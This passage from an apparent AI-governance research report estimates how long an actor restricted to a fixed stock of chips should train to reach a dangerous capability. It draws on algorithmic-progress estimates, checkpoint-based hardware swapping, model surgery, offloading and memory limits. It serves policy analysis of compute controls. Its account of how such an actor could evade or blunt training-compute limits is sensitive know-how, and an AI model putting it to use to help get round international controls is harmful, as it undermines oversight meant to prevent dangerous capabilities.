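By this measure, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14. That is a fall by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. The optimal run length is 1.44 times the halving time, so the interval corresponds to runs of 7 to 20 months. The real uncertainty is wider. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later Epoch AI piece by a researcher who worked on the study, acknowledges that the formula treats all developers' methods as equally good at any given time. They clearly are not, and the error could make the estimate much too high or too low.

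*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a capability score, computed from results on 38 benchmarks, in place of the loss. The calculation assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k), and the optimal run length is simply k/Δb years. Among leading models, Δb was 0.297. The average k across three generations of Meta's Llama models was 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6.

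The least certain input is k, because it rests on only 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone imply a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models alone imply 20. For an actor with fixed hardware, the optimal run lasts 8.7 months at a factor of 4 and 4.0 months at a factor of 20. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to drop it, and their full range for k is 1 to 50.

MIRI's method is more direct. For a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it lists each model that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. A line fitted through those models shows how fast the compute needed to reach that score fell. MIRI repeated this for scores across the index, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was a factor of 16 a year, and the subjectively weighted mean was 57, which the paper's title rounds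 up to 60.

The rates for individual levels range from 2× to 30,000× a year. Grok 3 inflates the highest figure. It was the first model in the data to reach its level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, a difference too large to come from a week's improvement in methods. Even without Grok 3, the rate for that level is about 3,300× a year. MIRI's overall judgement, which also takes earlier studies into account, is 20× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

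A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B drove the result, arguing that both had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter withdrew the claim after a rerun without them still gave a mean of 44× per year and a median of 16×. But the choice of target does matter. At the level that Llama 3.1 405B was the first to reach, the measured rate was 210× per year. The compute an actor needs to match an inefficient model will therefore fall very quickly at first.

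### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training and ends in 2023, before developers began to train models to reason at length. MIRI measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the goal is attainable and can train on the output of existing models.

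Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, can save a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's article, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the larger model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out models known to be distilled, while MIRI includes them, arguing that developers will use existing models whenever they can.

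For an actor outside the rules, MIRI's choice is right only if the actor has a suitable model to learn from. If that model's weights are public and it already has the dangerous capability, the actor can copy it and has no reason to train anything. If the model is available only as an online service, its owner can refuse access. The highest rates therefore apply partly to a situation where ungoverned training hardware matters least.

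MIRI also scores each model at its highest reasoning effort. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, so it can reach a given score with less training but uses more computing for every answer. MIRI considers the extra computing minor, since a single dangerous task usually needs little. The same reader disagreed, at least for tasks of economic value. Newer models may also do better on these benchmarks because their developers trained with such tests in mind, which would make progress look faster than it is.

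Other estimates are near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a factor of about 4 a year, and a factor of about 3 that researchers derived from falling prices for open models. The second figure is for the cost of running models, so it only weakly supports Ho and colleagues' estimate. After comparing the main estimates, Epoch AI's writer chooses a factor of 10 a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The optimal run length is 5.2 months at a factor of 10, 17 months at 2 and 3 months at 50.

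If other developers have already reached the capability and described how, a reasonable middle estimate for the actor is about 10 times a year. If nobody has reached it, the actor has nothing to catch up with, so 3 times a year is a safer assumption.

### Whether a fixed cluster gets the full rate

All the rates above come from a period when training runs grew several times larger each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that these rates apply to an actor whose hardware stays the same.

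They trained small models with one improvement removed at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, the earlier standard for language models, to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

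Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues increased the compute. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. It reached 352-fold when they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that size, Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, multiplied the gain by 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that total comes from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which both help more in larger runs. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

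A small cluster can still get large gains, because scale here means the compute of the run, not the number of chips. In 11 months, 1,000 H100-equivalents do 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 900 times the 2023 figure in the extrapolation. A slow run on few chips benefits from the Transformer as much as a fast run that uses the same compute.

The usual estimates of yearly progress in methods overstate what an actor gains by waiting if its runs stay the same size. A developer whose runs keep growing gets more out of the Transformer every year without inventing anything, and these estimates count that gain as progress in methods. An actor whose runs don't grow gets the Transformer's advantage once, and after that waiting brings only what researchers newly invent. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year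 when measured against LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers.

These figures allow a rough estimate for a run of constant size. Excluding the 2017 switch to the Transformer, the gains multiply to about 10-fold (3.7 × 2.6). Even if they all came between 2017 and 2023, that is a gain of just under 1.5 times a year, which makes the optimal run length about two and a half years.

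That figure is probably too low for methods as a whole, because it leaves out better data, post-training and reasoning. It also depends on experiments with at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and under 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI's article, models have recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a fixed cluster gets the full threefold gain every year.

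*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a limiting case in which better algorithms raise capability only while a developer has enough training compute to exploit them. An actor with fixed hardware would then reach a capability ceiling, however long it waited for better algorithms. The paper doesn't claim that real progress works this way.

If data is now the main source of progress, an outside actor is better placed, because anyone who can download a good dataset benefits from it, whatever chips they own. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the open recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and they attribute most of the improvement to data. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, is far larger, and its makers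 used a trained classifier to select text likely to improve a model.

Whether other methods reach the actor depends on whether developers publish them. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues examined were all public, and on a logarithmic scale they account for about four fifths of the gain that Ho and colleagues measured. Up to 2023, then, an outsider would have missed little because of secrecy. Leading companies have since become less open, but others still publish a lot. MIRI gives the example of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, performed better and used about a tenth of the training compute. Alibaba released the weights of both.

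An actor cut off from new publications would have to find improvements itself, using chips that it also needs for training. If it found none, g would be zero and the rule would set no limit on the run's length, though the other limits would still apply. The actor should then start the run at once.

The new methods that these estimates count seldom require new chips. The estimates measure how many operations a run needs, and a better optimiser or cleaner data reduces that number on any chip. Techniques that depend on recent hardware mostly make each operation faster. For example, Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, can't do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so its owner misses the speed gain from that format but still gets all the savings in FLOP. A partial exception is the mixture-of-experts design, which saves compute but needs enough memory to hold all the parameters.

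### Slower progress under an international agreement

Controls on hardware might come with controls on research, and then methods would improve more slowly for everyone. Rahman calculates the optimal run length for that case. The growth rates come from correspondence with Aaron Scher and his co-authors, who in 2025 proposed an international agreement against the premature creation of superintelligence. Their proposal is meant to stop progress in algorithms and AI hardware completely. Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic and assumes yearly growth of 6 per cent in hardware, 50 per cent in software and 3 per cent in investment:

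1/(ln 1.06 + ln 1.50 + ln 1.03) = 1/0.493 = 2.03 years, or 740 days

The same formula gives 4.5 months at present rates. All three inputs behind the 740 days are assumptions about how well an agreement that doesn't exist would work. The software rate matters most because it makes up more than four fifths of the sum of the three. The optimum would be 15 months if methods still doubled in efficiency each year, and 3.2 years if they improved by only 25 per cent a year.

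An actor with no new chips and no growing budget has only the software term, so its optimum is 1/ln 1.5, or about 900 days. The 36-month run in the example is only slightly longer than that, and waiting barely helps:

| Wait before starting | Length of run | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 months | 36.0 months |
| 6 months | 29.4 months | 35.4 months |
| 12 months | 24.0 months | 36.0 months |
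| 24 months | 16.0 months | 40.0 months |

The best plan saves less than three weeks, whereas it saves a year when methods improve threefold annually. Under such an agreement, the actor might as well start immediately and train for three years.

A shortage of chips also causes a longer delay when progress is slower. When the best plan involves waiting, each halving of the number of chips delays the result by the time better methods take to halve the compute needed. That time is 7.6 months if efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, and 20.5 months if it improves by a factor of 1.5. At the slower rate, an actor with 100 H100-equivalents would need 8.6 years to reach the target, instead of a little over four at the faster rate. Slowing research therefore makes long runs sensible, but it also makes limits on hardware more effective at delaying a given capability.

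### A fixed capability or a place near the frontier

So far the actor has wanted a particular capability, such as the ability to help design a weapon, and hasn't cared what anyone else could do by then. For a state that wants to keep up with its rivals, the capability it needs rises as they improve. Two years on the same 1,000 chips therefore lead to very different results for the two goals.

If the actor trains continuously for two years with today's methods, it reaches 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two thirds of the fixed target. If methods improve threefold a year, it can wait 13 months, train for 11 and just reach the target. If they improve 16-fold a year, a run in the last four months would reach eleven times the target. If they improve only 1.5-fold a year, the actor's best option is to start now, which still gets it only two thirds of the way. The actor can therefore reach the fixed target in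 two years or soon after, unless methods improve slowly.

Keeping up with the frontier is much harder. The total of a fixed cluster grows linearly, by 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, while the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. Taking Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as today's level, which is probably too low, the comparison looks like this:

| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
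| 1,000 H100-equivalents, training continuously | 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Largest frontier run | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Frontier run as a multiple of the actor's | 200 | 500 |

Frontier runs may not keep growing at that speed. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months, while the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If training runs grew only as fast as chip sales, the gap would still widen, but slowly, from a multiple of 100 after one year to 125 after two.

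Better methods don't help the actor catch up, because the leading developers have them too. If methods improve threefold a year for everyone and the actor picks the best run length for each date, the frontier has about 600 times the actor's effective compute after one year and 3,000 times after two. If the frontier's effective compute grew equally fast in the past, the actor is 2.4 years behind after one year and 3.0 years behind after two. The actor's models keep improving, but it falls another seven months behind each year.

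An actor who wants to be as close to the frontier as possible should therefore start immediately and train briefly. During a run that starts today, the actor's total compute grows in proportion to the run length L, while the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of exp((g + h)L), where g is the growth rate of methods and h is that of frontier training compute. The actor is closest to the frontier when L = 1/(g + h). If methods improve threefold a year and frontier training compute grows fivefold, that is 4.4 months, and the frontier is still about 300 times ahead. Growth in hardware and spending shortens the actor's best run even though the actor can't buy chips or raise its budget, because its rivals benefit from both.

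At Rahman's restricted rates, frontier training compute would grow by only 9 per cent a year, and a run on 1,000 chips with today's methods would gain on the frontier. The frontier would be 66 times ahead in effective compute after one year and 54 times ahead after two. The gap would keep narrowing until day 740, so that is the best run length for an actor with fixed hardware trying to get as close as possible to the frontier. The best length for reaching a fixed capability is 900 days.

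## Changing hardware and methods during a run

The optimal run lengths given so far assume that an actor chooses its chips and methods on the first day and keeps both until the end. Real developers can move a half-trained model to other chips and change some of their methods during a run. If an actor could adopt every improvement as it appeared, it would lose nothing by starting early, and the argument for short runs would fail.

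### Moving a run to other chips

A run can continue on new hardware because a checkpoint saves all the progress made on the old hardware. It includes the model's parameters and the state of the optimiser, the procedure that uses the model's errors to adjust those parameters. Common optimisers such as Adam keep two running averages for every parameter. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

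To resume, the training software divides these numbers among the new chips and continues with the next batch. The new cluster can have more chips, fewer chips or chips of another type, as long as they can hold the model and run the software. If the batch size stays the same, only the speed changes. An actor outside the rules could therefore add chips as it obtained them. A limit on training compute would restrict little if each resumed run counted as a new one.

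### What extra chips do to the optimal length

Sevilla and colleagues worked out the optimal length for a developer who keeps buying chips during the run. The total money available grows as I(t) = I₀ × exp(g_I t), and price-performance grows at the rate g_H. The developer spends everything it has at the start date S, then spends new money as it comes in. By the deadline T, the chips have done this much computing:

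F(S) = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du, with u running from S to T

The first term is the compute from the initial chips. The integral adds the compute from chips bought later, where I′(u) is the rate at which new money arrives at time u and T − u is the time those chips have left to run. Although the article calls this hardware swapping, no chip ever leaves the cluster in the model. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero and dividing by H(S) × I(S) gives

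(g_H + g_I)(T − S) − 1 = g_I(T − S)

The terms with g_I cancel, which leaves T − S = 1/g_H, or 3.6 years. Without the option to add chips, the same developer's optimal run length was 9.1 months, because waiting to start was the only way to train with a bigger budget. A developer who can add chips can spend later money during the run, so the only reason left to wait is that the money it already has will buy better chips.

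With a fixed budget, the option to upgrade makes no difference, because a dollar still buys the most computing when 1/g_H years (about 3.6) remain. If the developer holds some money back for another year, it gets chips that are 32 per cent faster but run for 2.6 years instead of 3.6, so each of those dollars buys about 5 per cent less computing. The best plan is therefore to spend everything when 3.6 years remain, which leaves no money for an upgrade.

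Better methods shorten the optimum again. In May 2026 the article gained a further case, in which the developer can add chips but has to keep the methods it started with. Effective compute is then F(S) multiplied by the efficiency of methods at the start, which grows at the rate g_S. The optimal length L satisfies

(1 + g_S/(g_I + g_H)) × g_H L + g_S g_I/(g_I + g_H)² × (exp((g_I + g_H)L) − 1) = 1

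This has no algebraic solution, but a numerical solution with the article's 2022 growth rates shows that adding chips lengthens the best run from 6.5 months to 10.2. With the faster rates that Rahman uses, the optimum rises from 4.5 months to 6.3. The article's conclusion still gives 1.2 to 3.6 years for developers who can swap hardware, a range that ignores the new case.

An actor with a fixed stock of chips has no growth in hardware or money, so the equation gives an optimal run length of 1/g_S, or 10.9 months if methods improve threefold a year. Smuggling would change this only slightly. If it enlarged the stock by 10 per cent a year and every new chip joined the run at once, the optimum would be 10.5 months. A much longer run makes sense for this actor only if it can change its methods during the run.

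### OpenAI Five and its rerun

The best historical case is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. It trained by reinforcement learning, playing against copies of itself and adjusting its parameters to win more often. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. Only 180 of those 296 days were spent training, because the team had to restart several times or go back to earlier versions, so the run is a weaker precedent for long training than its calendar length suggests.

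During those ten months the game's publisher released new versions, and the team kept changing the model's inputs, actions and size. Restarting training after each change would have taken too long, so the team edited the saved parameters to make the altered model play as well as the old one, an operation it called surgery. To add units to a layer, for example, the team gave them random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. The new units had no effect at first, and further training gradually brought them into use.

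Some changes were harder to make. The model's main layer fed its output back into itself, so when doubling it from 2,048 to 4,096 units, the team had to use small random weights and accept a slight disturbance. The team introduced some new actions in a small share of practice games before using them in all. It also kept the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, at zero for several hours after a change so that the optimiser's averages could settle. The team mostly could not remove parts, so it fixed obsolete inputs at constant values and the model kept receiving them.

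More than twenty surgeries succeeded, and many others failed. The model grew from 43 million to 158 million parameters, and the cluster's size varied about threefold. The model still kept improving with further training. According to OpenAI, the final version won 99.9 per cent of games against the version from six weeks into the run.

To compare with the ten-month run, the team then trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final model, code and game version. Rerun took two months and 150 petaFLOP/s-days (about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP), whereas OpenAI Five had used 770 petaFLOP/s-days by the championship match. Rerun won over 98 per cent of games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped it, while OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill.

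A fresh start with the final design thus gave a better result with a fifth of the compute. But the team could not have started with that design, because they discovered it during the long run. Berner and colleagues give what they call a naive estimate that retraining after each of twenty surgeries would have taken 40 months, so surgery made sense while the team was still working out what to build. An actor who can read other developers' published methods is in a position more like the team's at the start of Rerun, because others have already worked out a design.

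The comparison slightly exaggerates the disadvantage of outdated methods, because OpenAI Five used part of its compute to train on older versions of the game. It also concerns a small game-playing model, and the parts a developer can change are different in a language model.

### Schedules without a fixed end

Until recently, the learning-rate schedule made it hard to extend a language-model run. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero over a length they fix in advance, often along a cosine curve. If the run stops early, the model is worse than one from a run planned for the shorter length. To continue past the planned end, the developer has to raise the rate again, which can disturb what the model has already learned.

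The warmup-stable-decay schedule instead keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that a constant rate with a final decay over 20 per cent of the steps matched a well-tuned cosine schedule. In a run of 20 billion tokens, even a 5 per cent decay came close. The developer can therefore wait until late in the run to decide when to stop. To extend a finished run, the developer returns to the checkpoint from before the decay, continues at the constant rate and decays again later, losing only the training done during the first decay.

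Averaging the parameters over recent steps can remove the need for learning-rate decay. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) chose settings for a 150-million-parameter model at 4 times the Chinchilla amount of data and kept them fixed up to 32 times that amount. The Chinchilla amount is about 20 tokens per parameter. The loss was never more than about 0.005 above that of separate cosine runs tuned for each length, and a model twice the size did slightly better than the cosine runs throughout. *WSM* (2025) replaces the decay by merging checkpoints, and reports an average of 64.9 on reasoning tests, compared with 63.2 for warmup-stable-decay.

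Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, builds the averaging into the optimiser and finds the largest benefit in long runs. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, a model with 120 million parameters reached the same loss in 31 per cent less training time than it did with a linear-decay schedule. At 20 to 100 tokens per parameter, the final loss was no better. The version that produced the 31 per cent saving gradually adjusts one setting over a planned period, so it isn't entirely open-ended, but the method also beat the schedules in long runs without that adjustment. Its loss curves are also unusually regular. For one model, Defazio used the losses between 5 and 15 per cent of the run to predict the rest almost exactly. An actor could use such a forecast to decide early whether a long run was worth finishing.

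Developers can also change the optimiser during a run. *Xmodel-2.5* (2025) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and switched from AdamW to the newer Muon for the last 20,000 of 560,000 steps. The average score on 13 reasoning tasks was 4.6 percentage points higher than with AdamW throughout.

All these models are hundreds of times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Still, the results make it unlikely that the learning-rate schedule would stop an actor from extending a run.

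### New data and larger models

Changing the data is probably the most valuable change an actor can make, since Patel and Han attribute so much of recent progress to better datasets. Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on new text. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes it as more practical than a restart when compute is scarce. The main danger is that the model forgets earlier material, so developers mix some of the old data back in. *Krutrim LLM* (2025), on a model for Indian languages, recommends beginning with a quarter old data and three quarters new, and resuming at the last learning rate.

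How much the model gains from new data depends on how long it has already trained. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this in more than 450 runs with models of up to a billion parameters. They trained each model on D₁ tokens of general text, then either switched to D₂ tokens of code or mathematics, or enlarged the model and continued with the original data. The final loss fitted the formula

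loss = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where A, E and the alphas are positive constants. A longer first stage gives the second a better starting point, but it also weakens the exponent on D₂, so each further token helps less. Mixing in a quarter of old data did not remove the effect. The researchers also saw larger gradients (the signals that tell the optimiser how to adjust each parameter) in models with a longer first stage, which suggests that these models are harder to optimise further.

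*Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) found a related problem in models that have to learn new classes or domains. Continuing to train on the old and new data together took about as long as retraining from scratch, but a modified procedure reached the same accuracy with 2.7 times less compute.

An actor could also enlarge the model during the run, though published results on this seem to conflict. In *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, Bu (2025) trained models with zero or one Transformer layer for 80 per cent of the steps, then expanded them to full depth. For a 60-layer model with 7 billion parameters, this saved about 80 per cent of the compute, and the loss was within 0.2 per cent of an ordinary run's. Earlier methods, which made models two to four times deeper, saved 30 to 45 per cent of the compute.

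The saving is so large because the early steps use almost no compute and Bu planned the expansion from the start. An actor two years into a large run has already spent the compute for its early steps. Liew and Kato tested something closer to that situation when they expanded a model from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and compared it with a new 1-billion-parameter model. If only the tokens after the expansion are counted, the enlarged model was ahead at first, but the new one eventually overtook it.

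There are other reasons for caution about growth. Bu's language-model experiments all used OpenWebText, which is far too small for a large run. *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) cites a finding that models grown in stages do worse on tasks that depend on memorised facts, which would be a drawback if the actor wanted the model to have technical knowledge. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model seems to help less than adding layers, since Bu considers the speed-ups reported so far to be temporary.

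### What an actor can postpone, and what it can't change

Post-training poses no such difficulty, because it begins after pre-training ends. An actor that starts pre-training today can finish it in two years and then apply whatever reinforcement-learning methods others have published by then. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a general shift toward building up capability over successive stages instead of in one. The reasoning methods that have driven much of the progress since 2024 are largely part of post-training.

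The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, is much harder to replace. A model has a separate set of parameters for each token in its vocabulary, and what it has learned about which tokens follow which depends on how the text was split. After a change, the actor can keep the inner layers but has to use compute to fit them to the new vocabulary.

The core architecture is even harder to change during a run. Surgery can add units that initially do nothing, but an LSTM has no parameters that correspond to a Transformer's attention layers, so a developer with a half-trained LSTM in 2017 would have had to start again to get most of the Transformer's advantage. Developers can adopt Chinchilla scaling partway through a run, but only in part. If a model has seen too little data, they can train it for longer, but they can't easily make it smaller.

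### How long a changeable run is worth continuing

A small extension of the 1/g model gives a rough idea of what these changes are worth. Split the growth rate of methods into g_c, for improvements that an actor can adopt midway, and g_f, for those it can adopt only at the start. If computing done in any month counts at the efficiency of the methods in use that month, the optimal length is

L = (1/g_c) × ln(1 + g_c/g_f)

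The table applies this to the actor with 1,000 H100-equivalents, whose run would take 36 months with today's methods. Methods improve threefold a year. The shares are on a logarithmic scale, so half of a threefold gain is a factor of 1.73.

| Share of progress the actor can adopt midway | Best wait | Length of run | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 months | 10.9 months | 24.0 months |
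| A quarter | 9.9 months | 12.6 months | 22.5 months |
| Half | 5.5 months | 15.1 months | 20.6 months |
| Three quarters | None | 18.1 months | 18.1 months |
| All | None | 15.9 months | 15.9 months |

The last two runs both start immediately, but the last is shorter because it improves faster. Nobody has measured the share directly. It could be three quarters or more if data accounts for most of the progress, or a quarter if architecture matters as much as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. Over that range, mid-run changes lengthen the useful run from 11 months to between 13 and 18, and bring the result forward by up to six months. This estimate is generous because it assumes that early training keeps its full value, whereas Liew and Kato found that a long first stage makes later training less productive.

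Starting again often remains the better choice. Suppose the actor is 12 months into the 36-month run and methods have become three times as efficient. A new run would take 12 months, while finishing the old one with unchanged methods would take 24. With half of the improvement added, the old run would need 14 more months, still slightly longer than a new run. Continuing is faster only if the changes make the rest of the run at least twice as efficient. An actor that adopted no new methods during the run would finish sooner by starting again at almost any time before the last month and a half.

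Slower progress strengthens the case for continuing the old run. If methods improve only 1.5-fold a year, as Rahman assumes for a partly effective international agreement, a fresh start after 12 months would take 24 months, the same as finishing the old run unchanged. Any improvement the actor could make to the old run midway would be enough reason to continue it.

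## Memory, data and experiments on a small cluster

A longer run adds computation but not memory or training text, and it ties up chips that the actor may need for experiments. However, a small cluster loses less time to communication between chips.

### What has to fit in memory

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The usual way to train on such chips is mixed precision, in which the chips do most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers and the optimiser keeps more exact 32-bit copies. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted what this takes for each parameter with the Adam optimiser:

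| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The parameter, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
| An exact copy of the parameter, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages, in 32 bits | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

At 16 bytes per parameter, 16 H100s can hold a model of 80 billion parameters and 1,000 can hold one of 5 trillion. This assumes that the chips divide all of this data among themselves. In the simplest form of distributed training, every chip keeps a full copy, so adding chips doesn't allow a larger model. Rajbhandari and colleagues removed the duplicates, which requires up to 50 per cent more communication.

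The real limits are somewhat lower, because the chips also have to store activations, the intermediate results used to calculate the gradients. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, these took about 60 gigabytes in one typical setting. Recalculating most of them when needed cut that to 8 gigabytes but required about a third more computation.

How much this matters depends on whether the cluster could train such a large model in a reasonable time. Training a model with N parameters on the Chinchilla amount of 20 tokens per parameter takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. Memory grows in proportion to the number of chips, but the compute needed to train the largest model that fits grows with the square of that number. At 40 per cent utilisation, n H100s would need about 0.24 × n years to train the largest ordinary model they can hold.

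| H100s | Largest model at 16 bytes per parameter | Time to train it on 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 billion | 1 year |
| 16 | 80 billion | 3.8 years |
| 100 | 500 billion | 24 years |
| 1,000 | 5 trillion | 240 years |

Memory therefore restricts an actor who has a handful of chips, or one who has a few tens of chips and is willing to train for a long time. With 1,000 chips, time becomes the limit long before memory does. Rajbhandari and colleagues noticed this in 2019. Their method could fit a trillion-parameter model on 1,024 of the chips then available, but they expected training it to take more than a year.

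Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because they need a lot of memory relative to the arithmetic they do. DeepSeek-V3 would need at least 134 H100s to fit in memory, and those chips could do its pre-training compute in about two years. Llama 3.1 405B would fit on 81 H100s, but they would take nearly 38 years to do its pre-training compute. An actor with 100 chips might not have enough memory to use the more efficient mixture-of-experts design.

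Older chips ease the problem because they have more memory relative to their speed. An 80-gigabyte A100 has less than a third of an H100's peak speed, so matching 1,000 H100s would take about 3,200 A100s, which would have three times the total memory. This difference also matters for proposals that set registration limits by memory.

Better software has also reduced the 16 bytes per parameter. In *FlashOptim*, Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026) store Adam's averages in 8 bits and shrink the other items, cutting the total to 7 bytes, or 5 if the software discards each gradient right after using it. They found no measurable loss of quality in standard tests, including fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters. At 7 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would fit on 59 H100s, not counting activations.

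### Moving part of the model to slower memory

If a model still doesn't fit, the actor can keep part of it in the server's ordinary memory or on solid-state drives, and move it to the chips when needed. Engineers call this offloading. The extra capacity is cheap, but the links to the chips are slow.

Published slowdowns from offloading range from severe to none. *MLP-Offload* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2025) reports that one training step of a 20-billion-parameter model took 0.4 seconds with everything in the chips' memory. The step took 3.7 seconds with the optimiser's numbers in ordinary memory and 67 seconds with them on a drive, about 170 times as long as with everything in the chips' memory. The paper's software makes offloaded training 2.5 times faster than the best earlier system.

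The 170-fold slowdown, which would rule out drives for any serious run, comes from very small batches. Four H100s, the number in the server that Maurya and colleagues examined, can process only about 5,000 tokens with such a model in 0.4 seconds. The optimiser's numbers have to move once per step, however large the batch is. With batches of 16 million tokens, as in the later part of Meta's run, the arithmetic for one step would take these four chips about 20 minutes, and an extra minute for the drives would add only about 5 per cent. Drives would therefore slow a small cluster relatively little if it already takes a long time over each step.

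Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, go further and keep the whole model in ordinary memory. The chip holds only the layer it is working on while it fetches the next one. One H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, could train models of up to 120 billion parameters in a server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. An A100 with a standard link ran at 128 trillion FLOP/s for a model with 7 billion parameters and 114 trillion for one with 32 billion. These speeds are 41 and 37 per cent of the chip's peak, about as good as ordinary training on a large cluster.

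Nvidia's GH200, which joins a chip of the H100 generation to a processor over a much faster link, may remove the slowdown from offloading. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) found that older offloading software left this chip idle for 40 to 50 per cent of each step. The team's own software kept it busy almost all the time and was up to 67 per cent faster than training without offloading, because the freed memory allowed more efficient settings. Sixteen of these chips could train a model with 200 billion parameters, and the team trained one with 175 billion for 80,000 steps. Offloading to drives slows training more. *SlideFormer*, the system in *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026), needs 60 to 80 per cent less ordinary memory when it uses drives, but loses 30 to 50 per cent of its speed.

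None of this gives the actor more computing power. On a GH200, Yuan and colleagues measured about 250 trillion FLOP/s for the 32-billion-parameter model. At that speed, one chip would need almost 16 years to train the model on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained a 14-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, at 341 tokens a second. Training that model at the same ratio would take 26 years. Their system is useful for fine-tuning, which needs far less computation, but pre-training with it is limited by time instead of memory.

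### Training a small model for longer

An actor can also avoid the memory problem by choosing a smaller model and training it on more data. Researchers call this overtraining. It works, but with diminishing returns, and the loss formula that Ho and colleagues adapted shows how fast they set in. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula to more than 400 training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and obtained different constants:

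loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. More tokens shrink only the last term, so the loss of a model of fixed size can never fall below the sum of the first two.

For a given amount of compute C, the best model size follows from replacing D with C/6N and setting the derivative to zero. At that point,

0.3478 × 482.01/N^0.3478 = 0.3658 × 2085.43/D^0.3658

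The two exponents are almost equal, so parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate, each slightly more than tripling when compute grows tenfold.

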